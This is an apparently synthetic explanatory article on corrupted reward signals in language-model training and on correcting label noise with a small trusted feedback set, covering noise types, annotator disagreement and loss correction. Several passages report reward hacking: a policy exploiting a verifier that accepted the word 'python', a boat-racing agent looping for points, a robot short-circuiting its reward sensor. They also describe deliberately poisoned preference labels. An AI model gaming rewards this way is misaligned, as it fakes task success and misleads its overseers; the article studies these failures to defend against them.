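# Detecting and correcting corrupted reward signals with a small trusted feedback set

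## What a corrupted reward signal is and how a trusted set might repair it

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes to earn higher rewards. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can write fluently, to make its answers more helpful, safer or more often correct. Researchers call the model in training the policy. Its rewards come from feedback given by people who compare answers, models that imitate those people, or programs that check results.

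Some of this feedback is wrong. Annotators, the people paid to judge answers, misread them or get tired. Checking programs reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, and an outsider may deliberately insert false judgments. Training on such rewards makes a policy better at earning them, but not always better at the task. One proposed remedy starts from a small set of carefully verified feedback, called the trusted set (papers also call it gold, clean or anchor data). Developers compare it with the far larger untrusted set, in which any item may be wrong. The comparison should show where the untrusted feedback is wrong, so that they can remove or offset the errors without checking everything by hand.

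### From judgments to rewards

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a general-purpose model on good example answers. That model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score any answer. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

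A choice between two answers is not yet a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, supplies the link:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, annotators should choose each answer half the time. If one score is 2 points higher, they should choose that answer 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the data. This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher.

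The formula also implies that when the reward model already clearly favors the better answer, a wrong label affects it more than a correct one. Suppose the model gives the better answer a lead of 2. A correct label produces a loss of 0.13 and widens the lead slightly, with a gradient of 0.12. A flipped label produces a loss of 2.13 and narrows the lead with a gradient of 0.88, about seven times as large. Correct labels can still outweigh flipped ones if there are enough of them.

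Policy training then maximises the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's answers differ from those of the model it started as. Developers include it partly because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A verifier compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs a program against unit tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In a common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several answers to each prompt. GRPO weights each answer's update by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, that answer gets a weight of +1.73 and the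 other three get −0.58. If the accepted answer is wrong, the update still moves the policy towards it with the same weight a correct answer would get, and away from the other three, even if one of them is right.

Verifiers make such mistakes often enough to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the problem. One audit in the survey tested four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers.

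### Observed reward and intended reward

A reward is corrupted when the observed reward differs from the intended one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea. Every state has a true reward, and a corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns it into the reward that the learner observes. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function for the shower maps every true reward to the maximum, while elsewhere it leaves rewards unchanged. For a language model, the "state" is a prompt together with an answer. Everitt and colleagues stress that corruption is harder to deal with than ordinary measurement noise because the observed reward need not equal the true one even on average, so taking more readings in the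 shower would not help the robot.

Everitt and colleagues also give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again and losing every race. They count this as corruption because the designers wanted the boat to win. On a stricter view, it is a different problem, since the game recorded its points correctly but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count.

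The two failures need different repairs. If "intended reward" means the reward that the stated criterion gives when applied correctly, the boat's points are uncorrupted and the criterion is at fault. An expert who rechecked the points would confirm them all, so a trusted set built on the same criterion would not reveal the fault. Gupta and Joshi describe a case from medicine, where a judge model scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. With a weak judge, a growing share of the newly credited criteria were credited wrongly. A strong judge showed no such trend, but better checking did not fix the rubric itself, and judges working without it still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

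Whether a reward is corrupted depends on the criterion. If a response reaches the correct final answer through invalid steps, the reward is accurate when only the answer counts, but it is a false positive (a reward for a response that fails the criterion) when the reasoning counts too.

### Five kinds of corruption

Random corruption flips every label with the same probability. For example, an annotator might press the wrong button in one comparison out of five, regardless of the answers. An answer that should win 88% of comparisons will then win about 73% of the recorded ones, and its fitted Bradley–Terry lead will shrink from 2 points to about 1. The better answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

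With class-conditional corruption, the probability of an error depends only on the true label. For example, a strict marker might reject one correct answer in ten, picked at random, and never accept a wrong one. The false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that are rewarded) and the false negative rate (the share of correct answers that are not) describe this kind of corruption completely, and researchers often use them to summarise real verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and a language-model verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The average gap in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, so it falls from 1 to 0.90 with the rule-based checker and to 0.50 with the language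 model. The two rates only approximate how real checkers behave, because formatting and notation cause many of the rejections.

Instance-dependent corruption varies with the prompt and answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, contrast two comparisons. In one, the prompt asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one answer moves it to 2 PM; hardly any annotator will prefer that answer. In the other, one answer offers a distressed person practical steps and the other offers empathy, and the recorded choice depends heavily on the annotator. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates this by flipping labels more often when a reward model gives two answers similar scores. Such near-ties are the mild case, since choosing the wrong answer matters little. Errors can also consistently favour one kind of answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human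 Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that assertive wording skews how many factual errors annotators perceive in an answer, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a similar bias towards longer answers.

An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on arithmetic problems with a verifier that also accepted any output containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. An audit before training might have missed this error, because accuracy can collapse even when the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start.

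Adversarial corruption is deliberate. For example, a contractor might mark every answer that recommends a certain product as the better one, in a few hundred comparisons out of a hundred thousand. The overall noise rate would barely change, and the false labels would be consistent with one another, which defeats methods that look for labels inconsistent with their neighbours. SelectiveRM, the filter Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, works this way, and they concede that noise which imitates the patterns of clean data may break their assumption.

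These categories overlap. Exploitable and adversarial errors are both instance-dependent in the mathematical sense, but they differ from other instance-dependent errors in that a search, by the policy or by a person, concentrates on them. This difference helps explain an apparent conflict in the evidence. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulated three types of noise in preference data and found that they did similar harm at equal rates, whereas Gupta and Joshi conclude that for verifiers the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Gao and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pre-labelled comparisons, so their policy could not produce new answers, be wrongly rewarded for them and then produce more like them.

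### How much preference data is wrong

The common claim that 20 to 40% of preference data is noisy rests on how often labels disagree with a reference, such as an expert's choice or another dataset's majority, and the reference can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues give that range and support it with published rates, including 19 to 37% for crowd workers on one set of chat questions. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) restates it as the share of open-source preference data that noise has corrupted, which is a stronger claim than the underlying figures support.

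Estimates of label error in HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, vary with the method. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the collection and found that for about 25% of pairs, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, despite having been trained on the opposite label. In one such pair, the prompt asks how to study for a test. The recorded winner opens with "That's a tough one", and the models scored it 5.86 points below the rejected answer. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate portion of the data. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly supported the original label, and for 16.4% of the 500 where the scores most strongly contradicted it.

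In the SelectiveRM paper, Pan and colleagues surveyed five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. Roughly, Cleanlab trains a classifier on part of the data and flags an item in the rest when the classifier confidently predicts a label different from the item's recorded one.

| Dataset | Form of the original feedback | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
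| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity level, 0–3 | People and models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness rating, 0–4 | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Overall rating, 1–10 | Model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Comparison of two answers | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Comparison of two answers | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

A flag marks only a suspected error; Pan and colleagues note under their table that flagged samples "potentially" contain noise. The jump from 6% to 39% deserves particular caution because it coincides with a change in the form of the feedback. Pan and colleagues model single answers, and they seem to have counted the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair separately, since their 321,600 samples are almost exactly twice the roughly 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues report for Anthropic's data. But a "rejected"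 answer is only worse than the other answer in its pair and may still be good. If both answers are good, a classifier may well predict "good" for the rejected one and raise a flag even though the annotator made no mistake. Some unknown part of the 38.97% may therefore come from splitting pairs into single answers.

A low share doesn't prove that the labels are clean either. If annotators consistently reward confident prose, the classifier learns to predict that preference, so the biased labels match its predictions.

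The results of acting on flags provide further evidence. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method flagged a pair when a majority of six public reward models preferred the rejected answer. If every flag marked a real error, swapping the pair's labels would correct it and should do at least about as well as deleting it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the flagged pairs raised the trained model's average score from 6.32 to 8.48, but swapping their labels lowered it to 3.18, so many of those flags were evidently wrong. On Anthropic's data, deletion raised the score from 6.00 to 7.29 and swapping raised it to 7.01, so many of the flags there were evidently right.

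The error rate of human labels can be measured only where the true reward is known. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that, in simulated tasks for a robotic hand, people's preferences contradicted the known reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another, which is worse than chance. These results show that human labels can be this bad, though it would be rash to assume the same rates for chat answers. On value-laden questions, people may have no settled preference for a label to record, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

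The uncertainty matters because added noise does more harm at higher noise levels. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate over its starting point by less than ten points while noise stayed under 30%. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A developer who cannot distinguish 25% noise from 40% therefore does not know which effect to expect.

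### The case for a trusted set

Noise rates cannot in general be worked out from noisy labels alone, as Pan and colleagues note in *CleanRM*, so more untrusted feedback will not show how often annotators err. Suppose annotators approve 70% of a model's answers to some type of question. It could be that 70% of the answers are good and the annotators never err, or that all are good and the annotators wrongly reject 30%. It could also be that half are good, and the annotators accept all of those along with 40% of the bad ones. All three possibilities predict 70% approval, however many labels are collected. A careful audit of a hundred answers would distinguish them, since it would find about 70, 100 or 50 good answers, respectively.

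Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this point. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, then even the best learner's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible learner. Their proof pairs each possible world with one in which good and bad are swapped and the corruption swaps them back. The learner observes the same rewards in both worlds, so whatever it does well in one it does badly in the other. To get around this result, they assumed that some "safe" states have rewards the designers have made sure are true, and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. The safe states are an early form of the trusted set. Even under these assumptions, learners that reasoned explicitly about possible corruption could still fail almost as badly as possible. They found two ways to do better. A learner that picks at random among states with high observed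 reward, instead of seeking the highest, limits the damage when good states far outnumber corrupt ones. Richer data, which let the learner get information about a state's reward from outside that state, can sometimes overcome the corruption completely.

A trusted set of feedback could provide the same kind of outside information if five premises hold. The following sections test each premise in turn.

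1. The trusted labels are correct. Pan and colleagues expect to obtain them through expert audits or repeated annotation. Repetition averages out slips, but it confirms a bias that all the annotators share, and an attacker who reaches the trusted set corrupts the standard itself.

2. The trusted set covers the cases that matter. For one verifier in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, false negatives made up 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest quarter. An audit of easy problems would have given that verifier a nearly perfect report.

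3. The errors have a structure that few labels can reveal. Two numbers describe class-conditional noise, and a few hundred audited items can estimate two numbers tolerably well. An error probability that differs for every prompt and answer is another matter. A small set can say something about it only if similar items have similar error rates, and if the developer's measure of similarity is the right one.

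4. The correction survives optimisation by the policy. A trusted set describes the errors on the answers that existed when somebody labelled it, and training changes the answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a stronger one.

5. Somebody can obtain correct labels at all. An expert can recheck a sum or a short program. With a long research plan whose results will take years to appear, the best available expert may be unable to tell a sound answer from a persuasive bad one, and no budget then buys a trusted label. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on such tasks, which people cannot reliably judge unaided.

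## What makes a feedback label trustworthy

A trusted set helps only if its labels are correct, and you cannot tell whether a label is correct from the label alone. "A is better" looks the same whether a specialist studied both answers for an hour or a tired worker clicked at random. The definition of a trusted label therefore has to include how it was produced.

Four procedures can justify trusting a feedback label. In a formal check, a program tests the answer against a fixed standard, as a proof checker does. A delayed outcome allows the answer to be checked later, as when a forecast comes true or fails. In expert review, someone with the relevant knowledge, enough time and the reference material judges the answer without seeing the original label. In repeated annotation, several people judge the same item independently, or one person judges it again after a gap. Formal checks and delayed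 outcomes establish only the facts they measure, and a bad medical outcome, for example, can follow sound advice. Labels that record preferences mostly have to rely on expert review and repeated annotation.

Cheaper labels, such as a crowd's majority vote, often replace expert labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% of those where it was split. On this task, a unanimous vote was therefore nearly as good as expert review, but a split vote was much worse.

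Validation labels, which developers hold back from training to test a model, are another common substitute for trusted labels. The same annotators usually produce both the validation and training labels, following the same instructions. Holding some labels back makes the test fairer but doesn't make those labels more accurate.

Labels from a stronger model are also cheap, but their errors can mostly go in one direction. In the TikTok study, a Qwen language model disagreed with the expert on 29 comments, and in 26 of those cases it labeled the comment anti-immigrant when the expert did not. A second model may share the first one's bias. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two frontier models comparing research ideas agreed with each other 82% of the time, but each agreed with humans only about 64% of the time.

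Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reply that human labels should not automatically take precedence either. The three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 language models labelled texts from 14 political science studies using the same written rules. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that the students disagreed about. This is a good argument for using models where written rules determine the label, but it does not show that anybody's labels were right, since a misreading shared by people and models would produce the same agreement rates.

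### What "correct" means for a preference

Unlike a sum, a preference may not have a right answer. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues grant that a practical reply and an empathetic reply to a distressed person are both appropriate, and that "neither criterion is universally dominant". They then suppose that the true preference favours the practical reply and treat votes for the empathetic one as noise.

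An annotator who prefers a comforting reply to a practical one has made a mistake if they overlooked the practical steps, but not if they read both replies and thought the person needed comfort. Calling the practical reply "true" means deciding what an assistant should be like. A developer is entitled to decide that, but describing the decision as error correction hides that someone made a choice.

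*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly takes the single-answer view. It assumes that every pair has a noise-free preference, which is the label annotators would give if they made no errors. The method estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit the inferred preferences. The assumption suits slips and careless work, and it is practical because a policy needs one reward to maximise. But the method could rate an annotator as unreliable for consistently preferring empathy to practical help. It raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by up to 7 percentage points, but a language model picks the winners there, so the benchmark also applies a single standard.

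The opposing view is based on what people disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets.

| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Pairs with diverging preferences | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | 39% | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 | 3–5 | 24% | 0.39 |

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so both values are low. When Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the diverging pairs by hand, errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The length of the answers contributed to 38% and 44%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects taste or unclear prompts. But a preference for long answers counts as taste only if the developer is willing to reward it, and it is a bias if the criterion is accuracy alone.

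In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did not force raters to choose a single best answer. Twenty Malaysian participants marked answers as acceptable or not, with three participants and three answers per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won a majority, so naming a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. The percentage itself proves little, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would give about 80%. The examples are more persuasive. For example, Malaysia's independence dates from 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and from 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia, so an expert would have no grounds for correcting either date to the other.

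Such differences mostly do not fall between social groups, so building one trusted set per group would not resolve most of them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers. Among raters of the same gender, politics or ethnicity, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings, or 7% in a model that included interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

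### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Both views assume that annotators have a preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this, citing survey research showing that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they looked for people who had rated nearly the same exchange twice. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. But in just over half of those 136, the two replies were not identical, so the different scores may have been justified.

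In the remaining 44 cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 cases to raters having no opinion, 14 to raters forming a judgment on the spot from whatever seemed salient, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. They argue that adding parameters to a noise model would not be enough, because each type needs its own remedy: dropping the label, asking a better question, repairing the task or training on the preference, respectively. The attributions are their own interpretations. They also selected the 44 cases for their large gaps, so the cases show how far repeated ratings can drift but don't measure how often this happens.

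Wording also affects ratings. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that, in the authors' judgment, make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's harm scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

The study's most striking figure, that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, needs more caution. Annotators counted as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of their own scores, not if they scored a repeated item differently. Somebody who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones will vary more than somebody who condemns them all, so the measure may label careful annotators inconsistent. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when only the more consistent half of the annotators vote, and 11 flip when only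 the less consistent half do. Removing the inconsistent half therefore changes about 11% of the 150 verdicts, and the 18.6% seems to add the two counts together. The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so dropping them makes the labels stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

Annotators can pass attention checks and still label inconsistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were. They gave identical texts the top score in 46 of 48 attention checks, but when 24 ordinary pairs came back later in reversed order, they changed their overall rating on eight.

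### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, the practical reply, and 40% prefer B, the empathetic one. At least three situations would produce this split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a developer cannot determine the cause from anonymous forced choices, however many they collect.

| Behind the split | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts their own earlier choice | Raters who would choose "undecided" |
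|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 40% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer A and 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Ordinary preference data fill only the first column of percentages. To fill the others, a developer has to show some items to the same person twice and let raters decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested their result only on synthetic data, and it assumes that raters don't answer the second time by remembering their first choice. Repeating items also can't distinguish a rater's stable values from a stable misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent.

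If one expert who favours practical help labels the trusted set, they will label every pair of this kind A. Comparing these labels with the raters' votes then gives "A, with 40% noise", whichever row of the table is true.

A reward model trained on the raw votes learns σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A correction for 40% noise looks instead for p, the share of error-free votes that would go to A. If 60% of true votes for A stay as they are and 40% of true votes for B turn into A, then

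0.6 = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)

and the only solution is p = 1. The corrected reward model learns that everybody prefers A. Since σ reaches 1 only at an infinite lead, training keeps widening the gap until regularisation or early stopping halts it. If everyone really prefers A and some raters slipped, the correction has repaired the data. If 40% firmly prefer B, it has erased them. An expert who favoured empathy would turn the same votes into "B, with 60% noise", and a method that accepted so high a noise rate would learn the opposite.

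The effect on the policy also depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, the policy's odds of giving A rather than B are its starting odds multiplied by e^(lead/β). With even starting odds and β = 1, the raw lead of 0.41 makes the policy give A 60% of the time, and a corrected lead of 4 makes it 98%. With β = 0.1, even the raw lead makes it 98%. Leaving the labels alone therefore does not protect the minority when the penalty is weak, but it does preserve the evidence that people disagree about the pair, which a developer could use to train the policy to ask what kind of help the person wants.

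Standard training already loses much of the information about annotator disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model's scores for the two answers in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

A trusted set can record the split between annotators as the correct label. Suppose careful repeated annotation finds a 60–40 split in favor of A, but slips reverse 10% of the untrusted votes, giving 58–42. Correction restores the 60–40 split and widens A's log-odds lead from 0.32 to 0.41. This removes the effect of the slips and keeps the minority view. Some evidence suggests that keeping the split helps. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than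 training on majority votes. Part of the gain may come from volume, since they had 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 rated items.

### Building a trusted set

Written criteria let others inspect a value choice that would otherwise be hidden. For the distressed person, a rule might prefer practical steps when the person asks what to do and comfort otherwise. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague rulebook raised agreement among people, and between people and models. A good rule must do more than produce agreement, since a rule that the longer answer always wins would also do that. Experts also may not know their own rules. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adjusted a language model to imitate nine experts' scores for business proposals, and adding the experts' stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The model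 was small and the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so this is only weak evidence against written rules.

At least two people should label each item without seeing each other's label or the original one, and the developer should store their labels before they discuss them. A single expert's label can be unreliable even within their specialism. Two experts who rated 60 emotional-support replies for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing the replies were, but only 0.40 on how far the replies endorsed the user. If experts cannot double-label everything, developers can use disagreement between language models to find the hard items for them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested this on 825 expert-labelled utterances and found that the models' accuracy fell as disagreement among three of them grew. Experts should also label a random sample,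 because models that share an error will agree on it.

Annotators need an "undecided" option and should not be penalized for using it. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, people gave the same verdict on only 44% of comparisons but contradicted each other on only 10%. The rest involved ties, many of which a forced choice would have turned into apparent conflict. Separate options for "no difference", "I cannot tell" and "it depends on who is asking" are better still. Deleting the close calls would leave a trusted set with clean labels but no examples of the cases on which annotators are least reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days, and their "slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

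Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later, and estimate that a 5% repeat adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also say that judging one annotator takes 15 to 20 repeats. These recommendations conflict in a small trusted set. An expert who labels 100 items would see only five to eight of them again, and would need to repeat 15 to 20% to provide enough repeats.

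Each label should come with a record of who gave it, when, under which version of the criteria, and whether that person had seen the original label or a model's suggestion. The record should also include the labeler's briefing, since *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that changing people's beliefs about what an agent could do changed their preferences. Individual votes should be kept too. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 at first included only combined labels, and the public HelpSteer2 data left out the pairs with high disagreement. Outsiders could not study those disagreements until Zhang and colleagues published the individual votes with the help of the datasets' creators. These records also help a developer trace deliberately altered labels.

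## Estimating the noise from trusted labels and correcting the loss

The most direct use of a trusted set is to measure how often the untrusted labels are wrong. The developer can then use these error rates to change the training loss so that the errors cancel out on average, and can keep every untrusted label without knowing which ones are wrong. Researchers call this loss correction and developed it on classifiers of images and short texts.

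The simplest case has two labels, 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and class-conditional noise. Annotators record a good answer as 0 with probability μ and a bad answer as 1 with probability ν. The examples below use μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3.

### Backward correction

Let ℓ₁ be the loss for the model's current prediction on an answer labelled 1, and ℓ₀ the loss on the same answer labelled 0. With correct labels, a good answer would always incur ℓ₁. With the noisy labels, it incurs ℓ₁ nine times in ten and ℓ₀ the tenth time. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived two replacement losses, L₁ for a recorded 1 and L₀ for a recorded 0, that average out to the correct loss whichever label is true:

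Good answer: (1 − μ)L₁ + μL₀ = ℓ₁

Bad answer: νL₁ + (1 − ν)L₀ = ℓ₀

To solve for L₁, multiply the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtract. L₀ drops out, and the factor left on L₁ is (1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν, which equals 1 − μ − ν. The same steps with the roles exchanged give L₀:

L₁ = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

L₀ = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, these become L₁ = (0.7ℓ₁ − 0.1ℓ₀)/0.6 and L₀ = (0.9ℓ₀ − 0.3ℓ₁)/0.6. Averaging over the annotators' errors confirms that both are right:

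Good answer: 0.9L₁ + 0.1L₀ = (0.63ℓ₁ − 0.09ℓ₀ + 0.09ℓ₀ − 0.03ℓ₁)/0.6 = ℓ₁

Bad answer: 0.3L₁ + 0.7L₀ = (0.21ℓ₁ − 0.03ℓ₀ + 0.63ℓ₀ − 0.21ℓ₁)/0.6 = ℓ₀

The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning its average equals the loss on correct labels, whatever the model predicts. The same equations apply to comparisons if label 1 means "A is better", and a similar correction applies to the rewards in policy training.

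Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended the method to any number of classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). They put the error probabilities in a corruption matrix, with one row for each true label and one column for each recorded label. In the example, the row for good answers is (0.9, 0.1) and the row for bad answers is (0.3, 0.7). Their correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of this matrix. They named it "backward" because it goes one step back through the noise.

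The method requires μ + ν to be less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, annotators are as likely to approve a bad answer as a good one, so the labels carry no information and the formulas divide by zero. Near that point, the labels carry little information and the correction magnifies the effect of each labeling error. Subtracting the two formulas shows that the gap between L₁ and L₀ is the ordinary gap divided by 1 − μ − ν. In the example, one wrong label therefore changes the loss 1.67 times as much as it would without the correction. When both rates are 0.4, it changes the loss five times as much. Training needs more labels because of this extra variance.

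The corrected loss can also be negative. For the logistic loss, let t be the model's score, so that σ(t) is its predicted probability that the answer is good. Then ℓ₀ − ℓ₁ = t, and the formulas simplify to

L₁ = ℓ₁ − tμ/(1 − μ − ν)

L₀ = ℓ₀ + tν/(1 − μ − ν)

The added terms are linear in t, so each recorded 1 pushes the score up by a fixed amount, however high it already is, and each recorded 0 pushes it down. Across many similar answers, these pushes balance. But a large network can fit each answer separately and then lower the loss without limit by raising the score of every answer recorded as 1. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis for this reason.

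### Forward correction

The second method of Patrini and colleagues changes the prediction that enters the loss. If the model gives an answer probability p of being good, the probability that annotators record it as 1 is

q = (1 − μ)p + ν(1 − p)

Training then uses −log q as the loss for a recorded 1 and −log(1 − q) for a recorded 0. With more classes, the developer multiplies the predicted probabilities by the transpose of the corruption matrix. After training, the developer drops the correction and uses p.

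Suppose 80% of the answers of some kind are good. In the example, annotators record a 1 for 0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78% of them. The average loss is lowest when q equals 0.78, which happens exactly when p is 0.8. The model therefore learns the true share even though some of the labels are wrong.

The table compares the losses on one answer that the model considers 80% likely to be good.

| Loss | Recorded 1 | Recorded 0 | Average if the answer is good | Average if the answer is bad |
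|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | n/a | n/a | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary, noisy labels | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.36 | 1.19 |
| Backward-corrected | −0.01 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Forward-corrected | 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.38 | 1.13 |

Only the backward loss matches, on average, the loss on correct labels. The forward loss is a biased estimate of it, but Patrini and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction that minimises the forward loss on noisy labels also minimises the ordinary loss on correct labels.

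Forward correction is more stable, however, because its loss cannot fall without limit. In the example, q always lies between 0.3 and 0.9, so the loss for a recorded 1 stays between 0.11 and 1.20.

Backward and forward correction also treat individual wrong labels differently. Suppose the model considers each of ten good answers 95% likely to be good, and annotators have labeled one of them 0. With the ordinary loss, the wrong label pushes its answer's score down with a gradient of 0.95, while each correct label pushes up with 0.05, so the wrong label outweighs the other nine. Backward correction increases the wrong label's push to 1.45 and each correct label's to 0.22, for a total upward push of 0.5, exactly what ten correct labels would give with the ordinary loss. Forward correction reduces the wrong label's push to 0.22 and each correct label's to 0.03, leaving a small upward total.

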